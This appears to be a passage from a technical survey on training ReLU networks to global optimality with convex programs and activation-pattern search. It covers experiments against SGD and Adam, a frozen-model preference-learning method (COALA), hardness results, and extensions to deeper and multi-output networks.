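Pilanci and Ergen's experiments in 2020 were small, such as the test on 195 colour images mentioned earlier. In 2022, Mishkin and colleagues compared solvers on 438 training problems, pairing each of 73 public datasets with six strengths of weight decay. They gave SGD and Adam the best of seven step sizes and three random starts for every problem. R-FISTA solved half of the gated problems about a hundred times faster than either. The augmented Lagrangian method solved 25% more of the ReLU problems than the best competitor. MOSEK often ran out of memory, even with 32 gigabytes.

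These results measure how quickly the methods reach a rough solution. Mishkin and colleagues count a problem as solved when the objective is at most twice the lowest value that any of the methods found, and that lowest value may be above the optimum.

In another of their tests, the labels came from a random ReLU network with 100 units. All ten runs of the convex solver classified the training data perfectly, while four of ten SGD runs got stuck at worse solutions. The convex program had an advantage because its sample contained 100 random patterns plus every pattern that occurred during SGD training.

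Test accuracy was similar for convex and ordinary training. Across 20 datasets, convexly trained ReLU networks had a higher median accuracy than those trained with Adam on seven, the same on four and a lower one on nine. Convex training gained most on a dataset of fetal heart recordings, where it reached 89.9% and Adam failed, reaching 36.5%. It lost most on a dataset of car evaluations, where it reached 87.8% and Adam reached 94.8%. For gated networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, convex training reached 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for Adam and 97.2% for SGD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 56.4%, compared with 50.1% for Adam and 54.3% for SGD.

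In some cases, the number of patterns had little effect on test accuracy. Mishkin and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 random patterns on a dataset of tumour patients, and the spread of accuracies remained stable even with few patterns.

Bai and colleagues report training loss, accuracy and time on two tasks. The first is to tell the digits 2 and 8 apart in MNIST, with 24 patterns. The second is to tell pullovers from bags in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with 18 patterns. All results in the table are for squared error and are averaged over five runs.

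| Task | Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 pixels | SGD | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 |
| | ADMM, 10 iterations | 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 |
| | Interior-point | 1.146 | 70.99% | 14,879 |
| Clothing, 784 pixels | SGD | 540.0 | 98.40% | 74 |
| | ADMM, 30 iterations | 119.0 | 98.52% | 424 |
| Clothing, 196 pixels | SGD | 677.1 | 98.12% | 25 |
| | ADMM, 30 iterations | 420.1 | 98.45% | 11 |

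On the digits, the solution closest to the global optimum is by far the worst classifier. The program has 37,632 weights for 11,809 images, enough to fit the training labels almost exactly, but the fit did not generalize to new images. ADMM did well because it stopped early, at a loss almost 200 times that of the interior-point solution. Bai and colleagues list ADMM as globally convergent, which is true if it runs long enough, but the ADMM accuracies here come from solutions far from the optimum.

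A low training loss does not always have this effect. With the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, the interior-point solution for the digits had a loss of 1.007 and a test accuracy of 98.21%, close to SGD's 98.91%. The interior-point method took almost four hours, compared with 62 seconds for SGD and about nine minutes for a version of ADMM that updates the vectors in small groups.

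Wang and colleagues tested convex training on features from large pre-trained models. An embedding model turned film reviews and pairs of questions into lists of numbers, which a small network then classified. They compared convex training with 50 patterns, drawn either with Gaussian vectors or with their geometric method, to training a network of 50 units with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For training sets of 200 to 2,000 examples, the convex methods reached a good accuracy sooner, and their test accuracy varied much less between runs, especially when data were scarce.

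### Preference learning with a frozen language model

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (May 2026) also combines a large pre-trained model with a small convex part. Developers often adjust a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people prefer and one that they reject. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, changes the language model's weights and keeps a second copy of the model in memory for reference. The paper introduces COALA, which uses fewer computing resources and keeps the language model's weights frozen.

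COALA trains only a two-layer ReLU network that takes the language model's internal features and predicts which responses people prefer. CRONOS first determines both layers by solving a sampled program with squared error. COALA then freezes the hidden layer and adjusts the output weights with AdamW, using a loss based on the preference pairs. This second problem is convex because the network's output is linear in the output weights. Each stage has its own global optimum, but neither is a global optimum for the language model, and the first is optimal only for the sampled patterns.

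The experiments used six language models with up to eight billion weights. On a dataset of simulated tutoring conversations, COALA needed 1,805 trillion arithmetic operations for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10,253 trillion for DPO. COALA ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the other methods used a data-centre card with 40.

A judge model compared the responses with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. After training on the tutoring data, COALA won 40.9% of these comparisons and DPO won 40.7%. After training on film reviews, COALA won 27.6% and DPO won 21.8%. In a blind survey of 107 people, COALA's responses were chosen 39.1% of the time for tutoring and DPO's 28.8%. For film reviews, COALA's were chosen 42.7% of the time and DPO's 24.8%.

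These comparisons don't isolate the effect of convex training. Much of the saving comes from freezing the language model, and training the small network by ordinary gradient descent would also take little compute with the model frozen. According to the paper, freezing also keeps the small network from learning preferences that the language model's features do not capture, such as a subtle difference in creative writing style, and makes the method less suitable for tasks that require a fundamental change in how the model writes.

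## 2021 to 2026: gradient descent and local search as movement between patterns

The convex methods described so far fix the activation patterns first and then find the best weights, whereas gradient descent changes both during training. While every unit keeps its pattern, the network's outputs on the training points are linear in each unit's input weights, as in a fixed-pattern program. When a step changes the sign of xᵢ·u for a unit with input weights u, that unit switches on or off at training point xᵢ, and the next step uses the gradient formula for the new pattern.

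Gradient descent can succeed or fail on the three-point problem with labels 0, 2 and 1. Suppose we train one unit with output weight 1, using plain squared error and a step size of 0.1, starting from a = 0.7, b = −0.1. The unit is active only on the third point at first, and gradient descent raises a and b by equal amounts to fit that point's label. After two steps b is positive, so the unit is also active on the middle point, and gradient descent raises b further to fit the label 2 there. Three steps later the unit is active on all three points, and it then converges to the global optimum, with a loss of 1.5.

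The start a = 1, b = −0.5 has the same pattern but a different outcome. The weights stop at a = 1.25, b = −0.25, where the third point fits exactly, leaving a loss of 4. In the starting region the gradient contains no term for the middle point, so the error at that point has no influence on whether the unit becomes active there.

### Stationary points are optimal for their own patterns

Wang and colleagues, who directly proved that the full convex program is equivalent to training a wide network, also proved a theorem about the stationary points where gradient descent can end. A stationary point is a set of weights where the gradient of the training objective is zero. At a kink, where the gradient jumps, they use Clarke's definition, which requires some weighted average of the nearby gradients to be zero. Earlier work had shown that the limit points of SGD are almost surely stationary in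 this sense.

According to the theorem, every stationary point of a two-layer network with weight decay corresponds to a global optimum of the convex program restricted to the patterns of the network's own units. These patterns assign each training point one of three values, because they also record where a unit's argument is exactly zero.

The proof compares two sets of equations. For squared error, let ν = y − f be the vector of residuals. If no argument is exactly zero, the gradient vanishes for a unit with weights u, output weight α and pattern D when

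α XᵀDν = βu and ν · max(0, Xu) = βα.

The inner product of the first equation with u has the same left-hand side as α times the second equation, so ‖u‖ = |α|. The first equation then becomes sign(α) XᵀDν = βu/‖u‖. This is also the condition for a non-zero vector to be optimal in the convex program, where the training loss must fall at a rate of β per unit of length. The program has a second vector for the same pattern, with the opposite output sign, and zero is optimal for it because XᵀDν has length β. In a convex problem, these conditions guarantee a global optimum.

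Once training has converged to a stationary point, any remaining gap to the best wide network comes from missing patterns. In Yin and Lesage-Landry's experiments, a convex program with all the patterns and signs of an SGD-trained network still lowered the objective. There would have been little or nothing to gain at a stationary point, so SGD had probably stopped before reaching one.

The theorem does not explain why gradient descent tends to find good patterns. A network whose weights are all zero is also stationary, and it is optimal for a program with no useful patterns. On the three points with β = 0.1, its objective is 2.5, while the optimum is 0.445. Among networks of any width whose units are all active on all three points, the best computes 0.478x + 0.970 on the data and has an objective of 0.860. It is a local minimum because small changes to the weights do not change any pattern.

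The converse of the theorem is false. If the only pattern is "third only", the optimum of the restricted program is (0.9, 0), with an objective of 2.095. This vector lies on the boundary b = 0. Gradient descent on the real network would cross that boundary, because raising b improves the fit on the third point and then on the middle one.

Wang and colleagues also ran gradient descent on a small example whose optimal solution has a single non-zero vector. In both trials with five units, every unit's rescaled weight vector pointed in the direction of that vector, so gradient descent had found the global optimum and split it among the units.

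### A way out of every local minimum, and a test for optimality

Another of their theorems shows how extra width helps. If m ≥ n + 1 + m*, where m* is the smallest number of units in an optimal wide network, then a continuous path leads from any network to a global optimum, and the objective never rises along it. For the three points, this requires at least seven units.

The local minimum with objective 0.860 illustrates the path. Its units are parallel, so we can move all their weight into one unit and set the others to zero without changing the objective. We then shrink this unit while growing the three units of the optimal network from zero, so that the outputs and the penalty change linearly. The objective is convex along this part of the path and lowest at the end, so it falls throughout, reaching 0.552 halfway and 0.445 at the end. Gradient descent may never take this path, because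 the gradient is zero along the whole first part.

To test whether a network is globally optimal, Wang and colleagues check the optimality conditions of the full convex program. For a stationary network with squared error, this means checking whether adding a small unit would lower the objective. As the length of a new unit in direction u (with ‖u‖ = 1) grows from zero, it can lower the training loss at a rate of |ν · max(0, Xu)|, where ν is the vector of residuals, and it raises the penalty at a rate of β. The network is optimal if the first rate is at most β for every u, which is the condition from the duality proof. Within one pattern, the expression inside the absolute value is linear in u, so the test requires solving two small convex problems per pattern.

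The network with objective 0.860 has residuals of about −0.49, 1.03 and −0.45. Adding the unit max(0, −x) with output sign −1 would lower the loss at a rate of 0.49, which is above β = 0.1, so the network fails the test. The optimal network passes because its residuals form the vector ν used earlier to prove it optimal.

A network that fails the test may still be the best of its width. The best single unit also has an objective of 0.860, but it fails because the test compares it with networks of every width. The test takes polynomial time only when the rank is fixed. With 100 training points in general position, it requires solving 19,804 small problems at rank 3 and 7.7 trillion at rank 10.

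### Patterns as the corners of a zonotope

Matena and Raffel describe the regions and their neighbours with the zonotope mentioned earlier, which is the set of all sums λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ where the xᵢ are the rows of X and each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Each corner corresponds to a pattern and is the sum of that pattern's active points.

For a weight vector w, a point z of the zonotope maximizes w·z when λᵢ = 1 wherever xᵢ·w is positive and λᵢ = 0 wherever it is negative, which is the pattern of w. If no xᵢ·w is zero, this point is the only maximizer, so it is a corner.

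For the three-point problem, the rows of X are (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the zonotope is a hexagon. The drawing plots the first coordinate of each sum from left to right and the second from bottom to top. At each corner, the second coordinate equals the number of active points.

```
3                     all
                  /         \
2        first two     ·     last two
             |                   |
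1        first only    ·    third only
                  \         /
0                     none

            −1         0         1
```

The two dots are the sums for the lists that no unit can produce, "middle only" at (0, 1) and "outer two" at (0, 2). They lie inside the hexagon, so they are not corners. When an edge joins two corners, their lists differ at a single training point, and the edge has the same length and direction as that point's vector. The successful run of gradient descent at the start of this section followed two edges, from "third only" to "last two" and then to "all".

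For m units, the zonotope is a product of m copies of the single-unit zonotope, and each corner assigns one pattern to each unit. In general position, neighbouring corners differ in one unit at one training point, so a corner has at most nm neighbours.

### Greedy search along the edges

Gradient descent uses only local information about the loss, so Matena and Raffel suspected that a search that compares whole regions could do better. Theirs keeps the output weights fixed, with half of them +1 and half −1, and works as follows:

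1. Draw random weights and take their patterns as the starting corner.
2. Solve the fixed-pattern program at this corner and at every neighbouring corner.
3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest loss, and repeat until no neighbour is better.

On the three-point problem with one unit of output sign +1, this search finds the global optimum from every start. Gradient descent can get stuck at "third only", which has a loss of 4 and neighbours with losses of 5 and 1.8. The search moves from there to "last two", with a loss of 1.8, and then to "all", with a loss of 1.5.

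In general, local search is not guaranteed to find the global optimum, because it can stop at a corner that is better than its neighbours but not optimal. Each step takes polynomial time but may still be slow. With 350 points, eight inputs and 16 units, a corner can have up to 5,600 neighbours, each with a convex program of 144 weights and 5,600 constraints.

A modified version accepts the first better neighbour it finds. It starts with the sign constraints that hold with equality at the current solution, because when a solution lies on a boundary, the region beyond may be better. It tries flipping all of these constraints together, then each one alone, and then the other neighbours. At "last two", for example, the solution a = b = 0.8 lies on the boundary for the first point, and flipping that point leads directly to "all".

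### Results against gradient descent

Matena and Raffel's first experiments used random inputs with labels from a random ReLU network. They compared greedy search against both 400,000 steps of gradient descent and a baseline that keeps its random starting patterns and optimises only the weights. The table gives some of the median squared errors. The column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be in the wrong order, so the table uses the only order that fits the paper's text.

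| Inputs d | Points n | Units that made the labels | Units trained | Greedy search | Gradient descent | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 0.0075 | 0.025 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 72 | 8 | 16 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |

Matena and Raffel conclude that greedy search significantly outperformed gradient descent, but the result depended on the width of the trained network. When it was as wide as the network that generated the labels, greedy search had a clearly lower median error in three of five settings, a similar one in the fourth and a higher one in the fifth. At 1.5 or 2 times that width, greedy search's median error was always below 10⁻¹⁰, while gradient descent's was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³. Some of that difference may be because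 plain gradient descent converges slowly at the end, not because it found worse patterns.

The last column shows that gradient descent searches for patterns. In the last row, its error is almost a million times smaller than that of an exact solution for random patterns, which it could hardly achieve if it only adjusted the weights within its starting region. Matena and Raffel suggest that gradients tend to be smaller in regions with a good optimum, so gradient descent leaves bad regions more easily. This can be true only on average, because the gradient also vanishes at a bad local optimum such as the one with a loss of 4.

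The second set of experiments used 350 images from each of two tasks, telling apart two similar MNIST digits and telling coats from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST. Matena and Raffel reduced each image to eight numbers and used the modified search. The table gives median results on the training data.

| Task | Units | Loss, greedy search | Loss, gradient descent | Accuracy, greedy search | Accuracy, gradient descent |
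|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 0.109 | 0.116 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| | 8 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| | 16 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 100% | 99.5% |
| | 32 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Clothing | 4 | 0.288 | 0.298 | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| | 8 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| | 16 | 0.003 | 0.139 | 100% | 95.9% |
| | 32 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy search has its largest advantage at 8 and 16 units. On both tasks, its loss is higher at 32 units than at 16. A wider network can always match a narrower one, so the search must have ended at a poor corner or reached its limit of 2,048 steps. These are training results, so they do not show which method generalises better.

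With enough units, one can choose good patterns without search. Matena and Raffel sort the training points by one coordinate and divide them into groups of d + 1. Each group gets two units with opposite output signs, both active on the group and inactive on all earlier points. If the points are in general position, some affine function takes any desired values on the d + 1 points in a group. The difference of the two units can equal that function on the group, by the same method that converts a gated unit into two ReLU units. The procedure can therefore correct one group at a time without changing the network's outputs on earlier groups.

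This method fits any labels exactly with 2⌈n/(d + 1)⌉ units, about twice the minimum found by counting unknowns. For 1,000 points with nine inputs each, that is 200 units. Matena and Raffel consider the method mainly of theoretical interest because the resulting networks are very ill-conditioned, meaning tiny changes to the input can greatly change the output.

### Are the hard datasets untypical?

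If greedy search works well in practice, the datasets in the NP-hardness proofs may be unusual. Matena and Raffel note that, as far as they know, none of the datasets in the proofs available in 2022 was in general position, whereas most real datasets are. This matters because a slight change to data that are not in general position can make the smallest possible loss jump.

In one example, the inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 0), and the labels are 1, 2, 2.5, 4 and 5. The best single unit outputs the first coordinate, which misses only the third label and gives an average absolute error of 0.1. If the third input moves to (3, η), a weight of −1/(2η) on the second coordinate lowers the third output by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the error drops to zero however small η is.

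The same trick breaks the set cover proof, where the unit has one weight per subset and must output 0 for every element. Suppose we add a tiny η to one subset's coordinate in every element's training point. A weight of −1/η on that subset then switches the unit off for all elements, and the loss is only that of choosing one subset, so the minimum loss no longer depends on whether a small cover exists.

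These jumps require weights that grow without limit as η shrinks. With weight decay or a fixed limit on the weights, the optimal objective changes continuously with the data, so this instability affects only the plain training loss.

Matena and Raffel conclude that training one unit is still NP-hard when the data is in general position. They modify the set cover proof by subtracting a small random positive amount from every coordinate of the elements' points, which puts the data in general position with probability 1. Their written proof shows only that a small cover gives a small loss, but the converse also holds. A large negative weight now raises the unit's argument for elements outside its subset, so it no longer switches the unit off for them. A large positive weight could switch the unit off, but it causes a large error on the subset's own training point. A small loss is therefore possible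 only if the chosen subsets cover every element.

The worst-case result for one unit in high dimensions therefore still holds. The modified proof does not cover the other hardness results, such as the one for two inputs and many units, whose data include many points that lie on the same lines. The experiments suggest that typical problems are easier than the worst case, but they used at most 350 training points and eight inputs for greedy search.

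### Patterns that keep switching late in training

Fixing the patterns of a partly trained network would be safest if they settled down during training. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, published in October 2026, found that they may not. Their theory concerns the inputs −1, 0 and 1 again, but the outer points now belong to one class and the middle point to the other. The network is

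f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g,

and they train it with the logistic loss. Every perfect classifier has |w| > |b|. Each outer point then activates exactly one unit, while the middle point activates both units if b > 0 and neither if b ≤ 0.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that if gradient descent with a constant step size stays where |w| > |b|, then w grows without limit and b converges to 0, the boundary between the middle point's two patterns. When b ≤ 0, only the outer points affect b, and they raise it. When b is slightly positive, the middle point also affects it, and late in training it lowers b more than the outer points raise it. As a result, b can fluctuate around 0 and keep switching both units on and off at the middle point.

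A network with 16 hidden units, trained to distinguish the digits 3 and 5 in MNIST, behaved similarly. The activation patterns of some images kept changing late in training. In 23 of 30 runs, the network eventually classified all the training images correctly, and from then on its patterns always allowed a perfect classifier. In the other seven runs, every hidden unit ended up inactive.

If a method fixes its patterns in advance by taking them from a trained network, those patterns may therefore depend on the exact step at which training stopped. The choice of step may not matter for the plain logistic loss. In the 23 successful runs, the patterns at any late step allowed a perfect classifier, and scaling up its weights brings the loss as close to zero as desired. In the small model, the limit b = 0 also satisfies the weak sign constraints of both patterns, so fixing either pattern does not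 exclude this limit.

With weight decay, the choice can affect the optimum, because the weights can no longer grow freely and the best vector may lie strictly inside one of the neighbouring regions. A sampled program could include both patterns for data points where a unit's argument is close to zero to guard against this, though doing so adds variables. Flipping several such points at once can produce a pattern that no unit can match, so each new pattern should first be checked for feasibility with a linear program.

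## 2021 to 2026: deeper networks and several outputs

Most of the exact methods described so far are for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In these networks, all hidden units receive the training inputs directly, and fixing their activation patterns leaves a convex problem. With a second hidden layer, the units in that layer receive the first layer's outputs instead, and fixing the patterns no longer leaves a convex problem.

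### What a second hidden layer changes

A second-layer unit gets its inputs from first-layer units, whose weights are still unknown, so its possible patterns cannot be determined from the data matrix alone. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, for example, no first-layer unit can be active at only the two outer points. But the second-layer unit max(0, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 0.5) outputs 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so it is active at only those two points.

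The other problem is that weights from different layers multiply each other. For example, suppose a chain of two units, max(0, v max(0, ux)), is trained on one point, x = 1, with label 1. When both units are active, the squared error is (uv − 1)². This error is zero at u = 2, v = 0.5 and at u = 0.5, v = 2, but 0.316 halfway between them, at u = v = 1.25, so the problem is not convex even with both activation patterns fixed.

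The rescaling from the two-layer case still works for this chain. Moving the factor |v| into the first unit replaces u with z = |v|u and leaves a connection of +1 or −1. The error becomes (z − 1)², which is convex. The rescaling fails if the first unit also feeds another unit with weight v′, because that connection then has the unknown weight v′/|v|, which still multiplies z.

### Hidden units that feed only one other unit

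Brand and colleagues showed how to train deep networks exactly when each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They presented the algorithm at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and posted a full version in July 2026. The network may have any number of layers and several outputs, and some of its units may be linear. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose +1 or −1 for every connection between two units. The rescaling that justifies this starts next to the output and works backwards, because each step changes the weights coming into a unit.
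2. Choose a pattern for each first-layer unit from the usual list.
3. For each later unit, divide the training points into groups on which the same earlier units are active. Within a group, the unit's argument is an affine function of the input, so a hyperplane separates the points where the unit is active from the rest. List these divisions for every group and choose one for each.
4. Solve a quadratic program for the remaining weights, which are the biases and the connections from the inputs.
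5. Repeat for all choices and keep the best result.

The last step is convex because the connections between units are now known, so the input to every ReLU is linear in the remaining weights. As in the algorithm of Boob and colleagues, the sign constraints rule out impossible combinations of divisions. Brand and colleagues prove the result for squared error and ask whether it extends to other losses. It should extend to convex losses, because the network's outputs are linear in the unknown weights.

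Let w be the number of hidden and output units. There are at most 2ʷ choices of signs. A unit has fewer than w units before it, so there are at most 2ʷ groups. Each group allows n^O(d) divisions, which gives the unit n^O(d·2ʷ) possible patterns. Choosing a pattern for all w units raises this to the power w, so the total time is

n^O(d·w·2ʷ),

multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the data.

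The factor w·2ʷ grows quickly. If four first-layer units feed two second-layer units in pairs, and these feed a ReLU output unit, then w = 7 and the factor is 896. With two inputs and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the bound for 20 points is about 10²³³¹ guesses. Trying every combination of the 2²⁰ lists across the seven units would take only about 10⁴² guesses. The bound is the smaller number only above about 3,000 points.

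Counting regions, as for a single unit, gives a much tighter bound. Once the signs are fixed, each condition for a unit to be active is linear in the free weights, so its boundary is a hyperplane in the space of those weights. The example has 15 free weights, and each training point gives at most 76 hyperplanes: four for the first layer, eight for the second and 64 for the output unit. The number of pattern combinations therefore grows only as n¹⁴. In general, the exponent is at most (d + 1)w, without the factor 2ʷ. Even so, the example with 20 points could require about 10³⁴ quadratic programs for each choice of signs.

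### Copying units to make a network trainable

Brand and colleagues can also convert any ReLU network into one that their algorithm can train. They work backwards from the last hidden layer, replacing each hidden unit that feeds k others with k copies that have the same incoming weights and one outgoing connection each. The enlarged network has the same number of layers and can compute every function that the original can.

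The enlarged network's size does not depend on the amount of data, but it grows exponentially with depth. In a fully connected network with ℓ hidden layers of λ units each and o outputs, the first hidden layer grows to oλ^ℓ units. For example, with one output, two hidden layers of three units each become layers of nine and three units. The enlarged network then has w = 13, so w·2ʷ is 106,496.

Training can give the copies different weights, so the enlarged network may fit the data better than the original could. For example, suppose a single hidden unit feeds two outputs, and the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 0, 0, 1 for the first output and 1, 0, 0 for the second. The original network's two outputs are always proportional, so its lowest possible squared error is 1. With one copy of the hidden unit per output, the copies can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which fit all the labels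 exactly.

The enlarged network's minimum training loss is therefore a lower bound on the original network's training loss, but the weights that achieve it usually do not solve the original problem. Brand and colleagues also warn that the enlarged network may generalise less well.

### Convex programs for three-layer branches

The convex program of 2020 has a deeper counterpart as well. Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, train a sum of parallel branches. In each branch, m₁ first-layer units feed a single second-layer unit, so a branch computes

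α max(0, v₁ max(0, x·u₁) + … + vₘ₁ max(0, x·uₘ₁)).

Every hidden unit again feeds only one other unit, so one can move the sizes of the later weights into the first layer, with zⱼ = |αvⱼ|uⱼ. The penalty determines whether the result is convex. Ergen and Pilanci penalise only the squares of α and the vⱼ, and require the squared lengths of a branch's vectors uⱼ to add up to at most 1. The smallest penalty for given vectors zⱼ is then β times the sum of their lengths, which is convex.

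Ordinary weight decay on all three layers would not have this property. For a branch with one first-layer unit, the smallest penalty would be 1.5β‖z‖^(2/3), which is not convex. Ergen and Pilanci conjecture that weight decay may be the wrong way to regularise deep ReLU networks.

The merging argument now applies to whole branches. If two branches have the same signs and patterns in both layers, adding their vectors zⱼ gives one branch with the same outputs on the training points and no larger penalty. A single convex program with vectors for every combination of signs and patterns therefore finds the global optimum if the network has enough branches, and at most n + 1 are needed.

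The paper's derivation correctly applies the second layer's sign constraints to the sum of the first-layer contributions. The theorem as printed applies them to each contribution separately, which would prevent first-layer units with negative signs from affecting the output. An implementation should therefore use the constraints from the derivation.

The number of patterns grows quickly with depth. When the first-layer patterns and signs are fixed, the argument of the second-layer unit is linear in the m₁ vectors zⱼ, which together have at most m₁r relevant dimensions. Ergen and Pilanci state that the number of patterns is O(n^(m₁r)) in the second layer and would be O(n^(m₁m₂r)) in a third, where m₂ is the width of the second layer. At rank 3 with ten units per layer, the exponents are 30 and 300. The formula they derive for the second layer has the exponent 2m₁r, but counting regions in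 the space of all the zⱼ confirms m₁r.

By their estimate, an interior-point solver takes O(d³m₁³n^(3(m₁+1)r)) time. With three first-layer units per branch (m₁ = 3) and rank 2 (r = 2), the time grows as n²⁴, so doubling the data multiplies it by about 17 million.

Their first test used only five training points in two dimensions, with three first-layer units per branch. With few branches, SGD runs tended to get stuck above the convex program's optimum. With more branches, all five runs reached it.

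They also report results on six small public datasets of 16 to 120 points, with seven first-layer units per branch. The convex approach had a lower training objective than SGD on all six and a lower test error on five. On the sixth, a fertility dataset, its test error was 0.505, compared with 0.355 for SGD. One dataset has 106 points with nine features, so a single first-layer unit can have up to about 600 billion patterns. The convex program for that dataset must have left out most of these patterns, so its solution is not guaranteed to be globally optimal. For two large image datasets, Ergen and Pilanci say explicitly that they sampled the patterns.

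They acknowledge that these networks are closer in expressive power to ordinary two-layer networks than to ordinary three-layer ones, because each branch has only one second-layer unit. Finding the corresponding convex programs for deeper networks remained open.

### Several outputs

A classifier with ten classes usually has ten outputs, so each hidden unit has ten output weights. Two units with the same pattern can then no longer always be merged into one. If their input weights are u and u′ and their vectors of output weights are g and g′, their joint contribution depends on the matrix ugᵀ + u′g′ᵀ. This sum usually has rank 2, but a single unit can produce only a matrix of rank 1. An optimal network may therefore need several units with the same pattern.

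In *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems Are Copositive Programs*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020) handle this by replacing each pattern's vector with a matrix V. With weight decay, the penalty on V is β times the smallest possible sum of ‖u‖‖g‖ over all ways to write V as a sum of matrices ugᵀ, where each u satisfies the sign constraints. Without those constraints, the penalty would be β times the sum of the singular values of V, which is easy to compute.

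With the constraints, the problem is still convex but becomes NP-hard. It is equivalent to a copositive program, which here optimises over sums of matrices uuᵀ where every vector u satisfies the sign constraints. Convexity rules out bad local optima, but an algorithm also needs an efficient way to work with the set of allowed matrices, and none is known in general.

Sahiner and colleagues solve the problem with the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, the algorithm finds the unit that best matches the remaining errors for each pattern. It then adds a small amount of the best unit overall and shrinks the existing ones. Finding the best unit for a pattern means maximising ‖RᵀDXu‖ over vectors u of length at most 1 that satisfy the sign constraints, where R is the matrix of remaining errors. An earlier algorithm does this in O(nʳ) time, so the whole method is polynomial in n for fixed rank r, including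 for convolutional networks with a fixed filter size.

Whitened data with n ≤ d are easier because the all-active pattern is enough. Whitening transforms the inputs so that the rows of X are perpendicular and have length 1. If a unit with weights u outputs z = max(0, Xu), the weights Xᵀz give the same outputs and have a norm no larger than that of u. Since z has no negative entries, these weights satisfy the sign constraints of the all-active pattern. With one output, this reduces the training time to O(nd²), but with several outputs the exact method still takes O(nʳ) time.

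If each label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the solution has a formula. Each class with n_k training points gets one unit, and the network outputs 1 − β/√n_k for the correct class and 0 for the others, as long as β is below √n_k. With 300 images per class and β = 1, the output for the correct class is 0.94. Sahiner and colleagues tested the formula on 3,000 whitened images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reached the same objective value as SGD in far less time.

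For other data, they propose a relaxation that replaces the hard set of matrices with a larger one that is easy to describe. The relaxation's optimum is a lower bound on the true optimum, and they state that the two are equal for up to four input dimensions. For whitened data the relaxation takes O(n²d⁴) time, but for general data it still needs every activation pattern.

In a test with 25 two-dimensional data points and five outputs, all five SGD runs with ten hidden units ended above the optimum that the Frank–Wolfe method found. With 50 units, SGD came very close to it. That optimum assumes a sufficiently wide network, so having too few units may have limited the ten-unit runs, as well as bad local minima.

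### Certifying one layer at a time

In August 2026, Yeganegi and colleagues proposed using pattern lists to check individual layers of a trained network. They freeze the earlier layers, so the chosen layer's inputs are known, and give its outputs a fixed target, such as the values that a later layer is meant to receive. Fixed-pattern programs exactly solve the problem of fitting the layer to this target by squared error.

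This search takes less computation than training a two-layer network of the same width because each unit has its own target, which lets the search treat the units separately. For three units with two inputs and 20 points, the search solves at most 3 × 382 = 1,146 programs instead of 382³.

A better fit to the layer's target does not guarantee a better network, because the later layers may produce worse outputs from the changed values. Yeganegi and colleagues therefore put the new layer into the complete network and recompute the original training loss. If the loss falls, the old network's loss was above the global minimum by at least the size of the drop, but the old network may still be far from the optimum even if the loss doesn't fall. Searching the complete list of patterns guarantees only that, with the earlier layers frozen, no other weights for this layer would fit the target better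 than the new ones.

A network can be far from the global optimum even when every layer is optimal given the others. One example is the network α max(0, ux) at α = u = 0, with a single training point x = 1 and label 1. Changing only α or only u leaves the output at 0, so each layer passes an exact check of optimality given the other. The squared error is 1, although α = u = 1 gives a perfect fit.

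Yeganegi and colleagues construct a less obvious failure, in which training keeps making progress. The network has two hidden units, one of which is inactive on every training point. They repeatedly freeze the hidden units and compute the lowest loss that changing the output weights can achieve. Each time, this is below the current loss, and gradient descent later reaches it. This happens infinitely often, but the loss converges to a positive value because the network cannot fit one training point without the inactive unit. With four training points that all have label 1, half the mean squared error converges to 0.125, although the network could reach 0.

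Bounding the distance to the global optimum requires a separate proof that the checks cover every direction in which the outputs could improve. Yeganegi and colleagues obtained such bounds for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 24 examples where they knew the optimum was zero. The bounds were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true distance, but the checks used gradient steps instead of lists of activation patterns.

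### Is every network of fixed size trainable in polynomial time?

In 2016, Arora and colleagues knew of no hardness result that ruled out training deep networks exactly in time polynomial in the amount of data. Brand and colleagues call whether this is possible a major open problem for networks with fixed numbers of inputs and units. Their algorithm does not cover networks in which a hidden unit feeds several others, which include most networks in use.

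*Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (2021) gives an exact training algorithm for networks of any depth whose units output only 0 or 1. For a fixed architecture, its running time is polynomial in the size of the dataset. These units are easier to handle than ReLUs because the activation pattern completely determines their outputs. Once the first layer's patterns are known, the second layer's inputs are also known, so no products of unknown weights arise.

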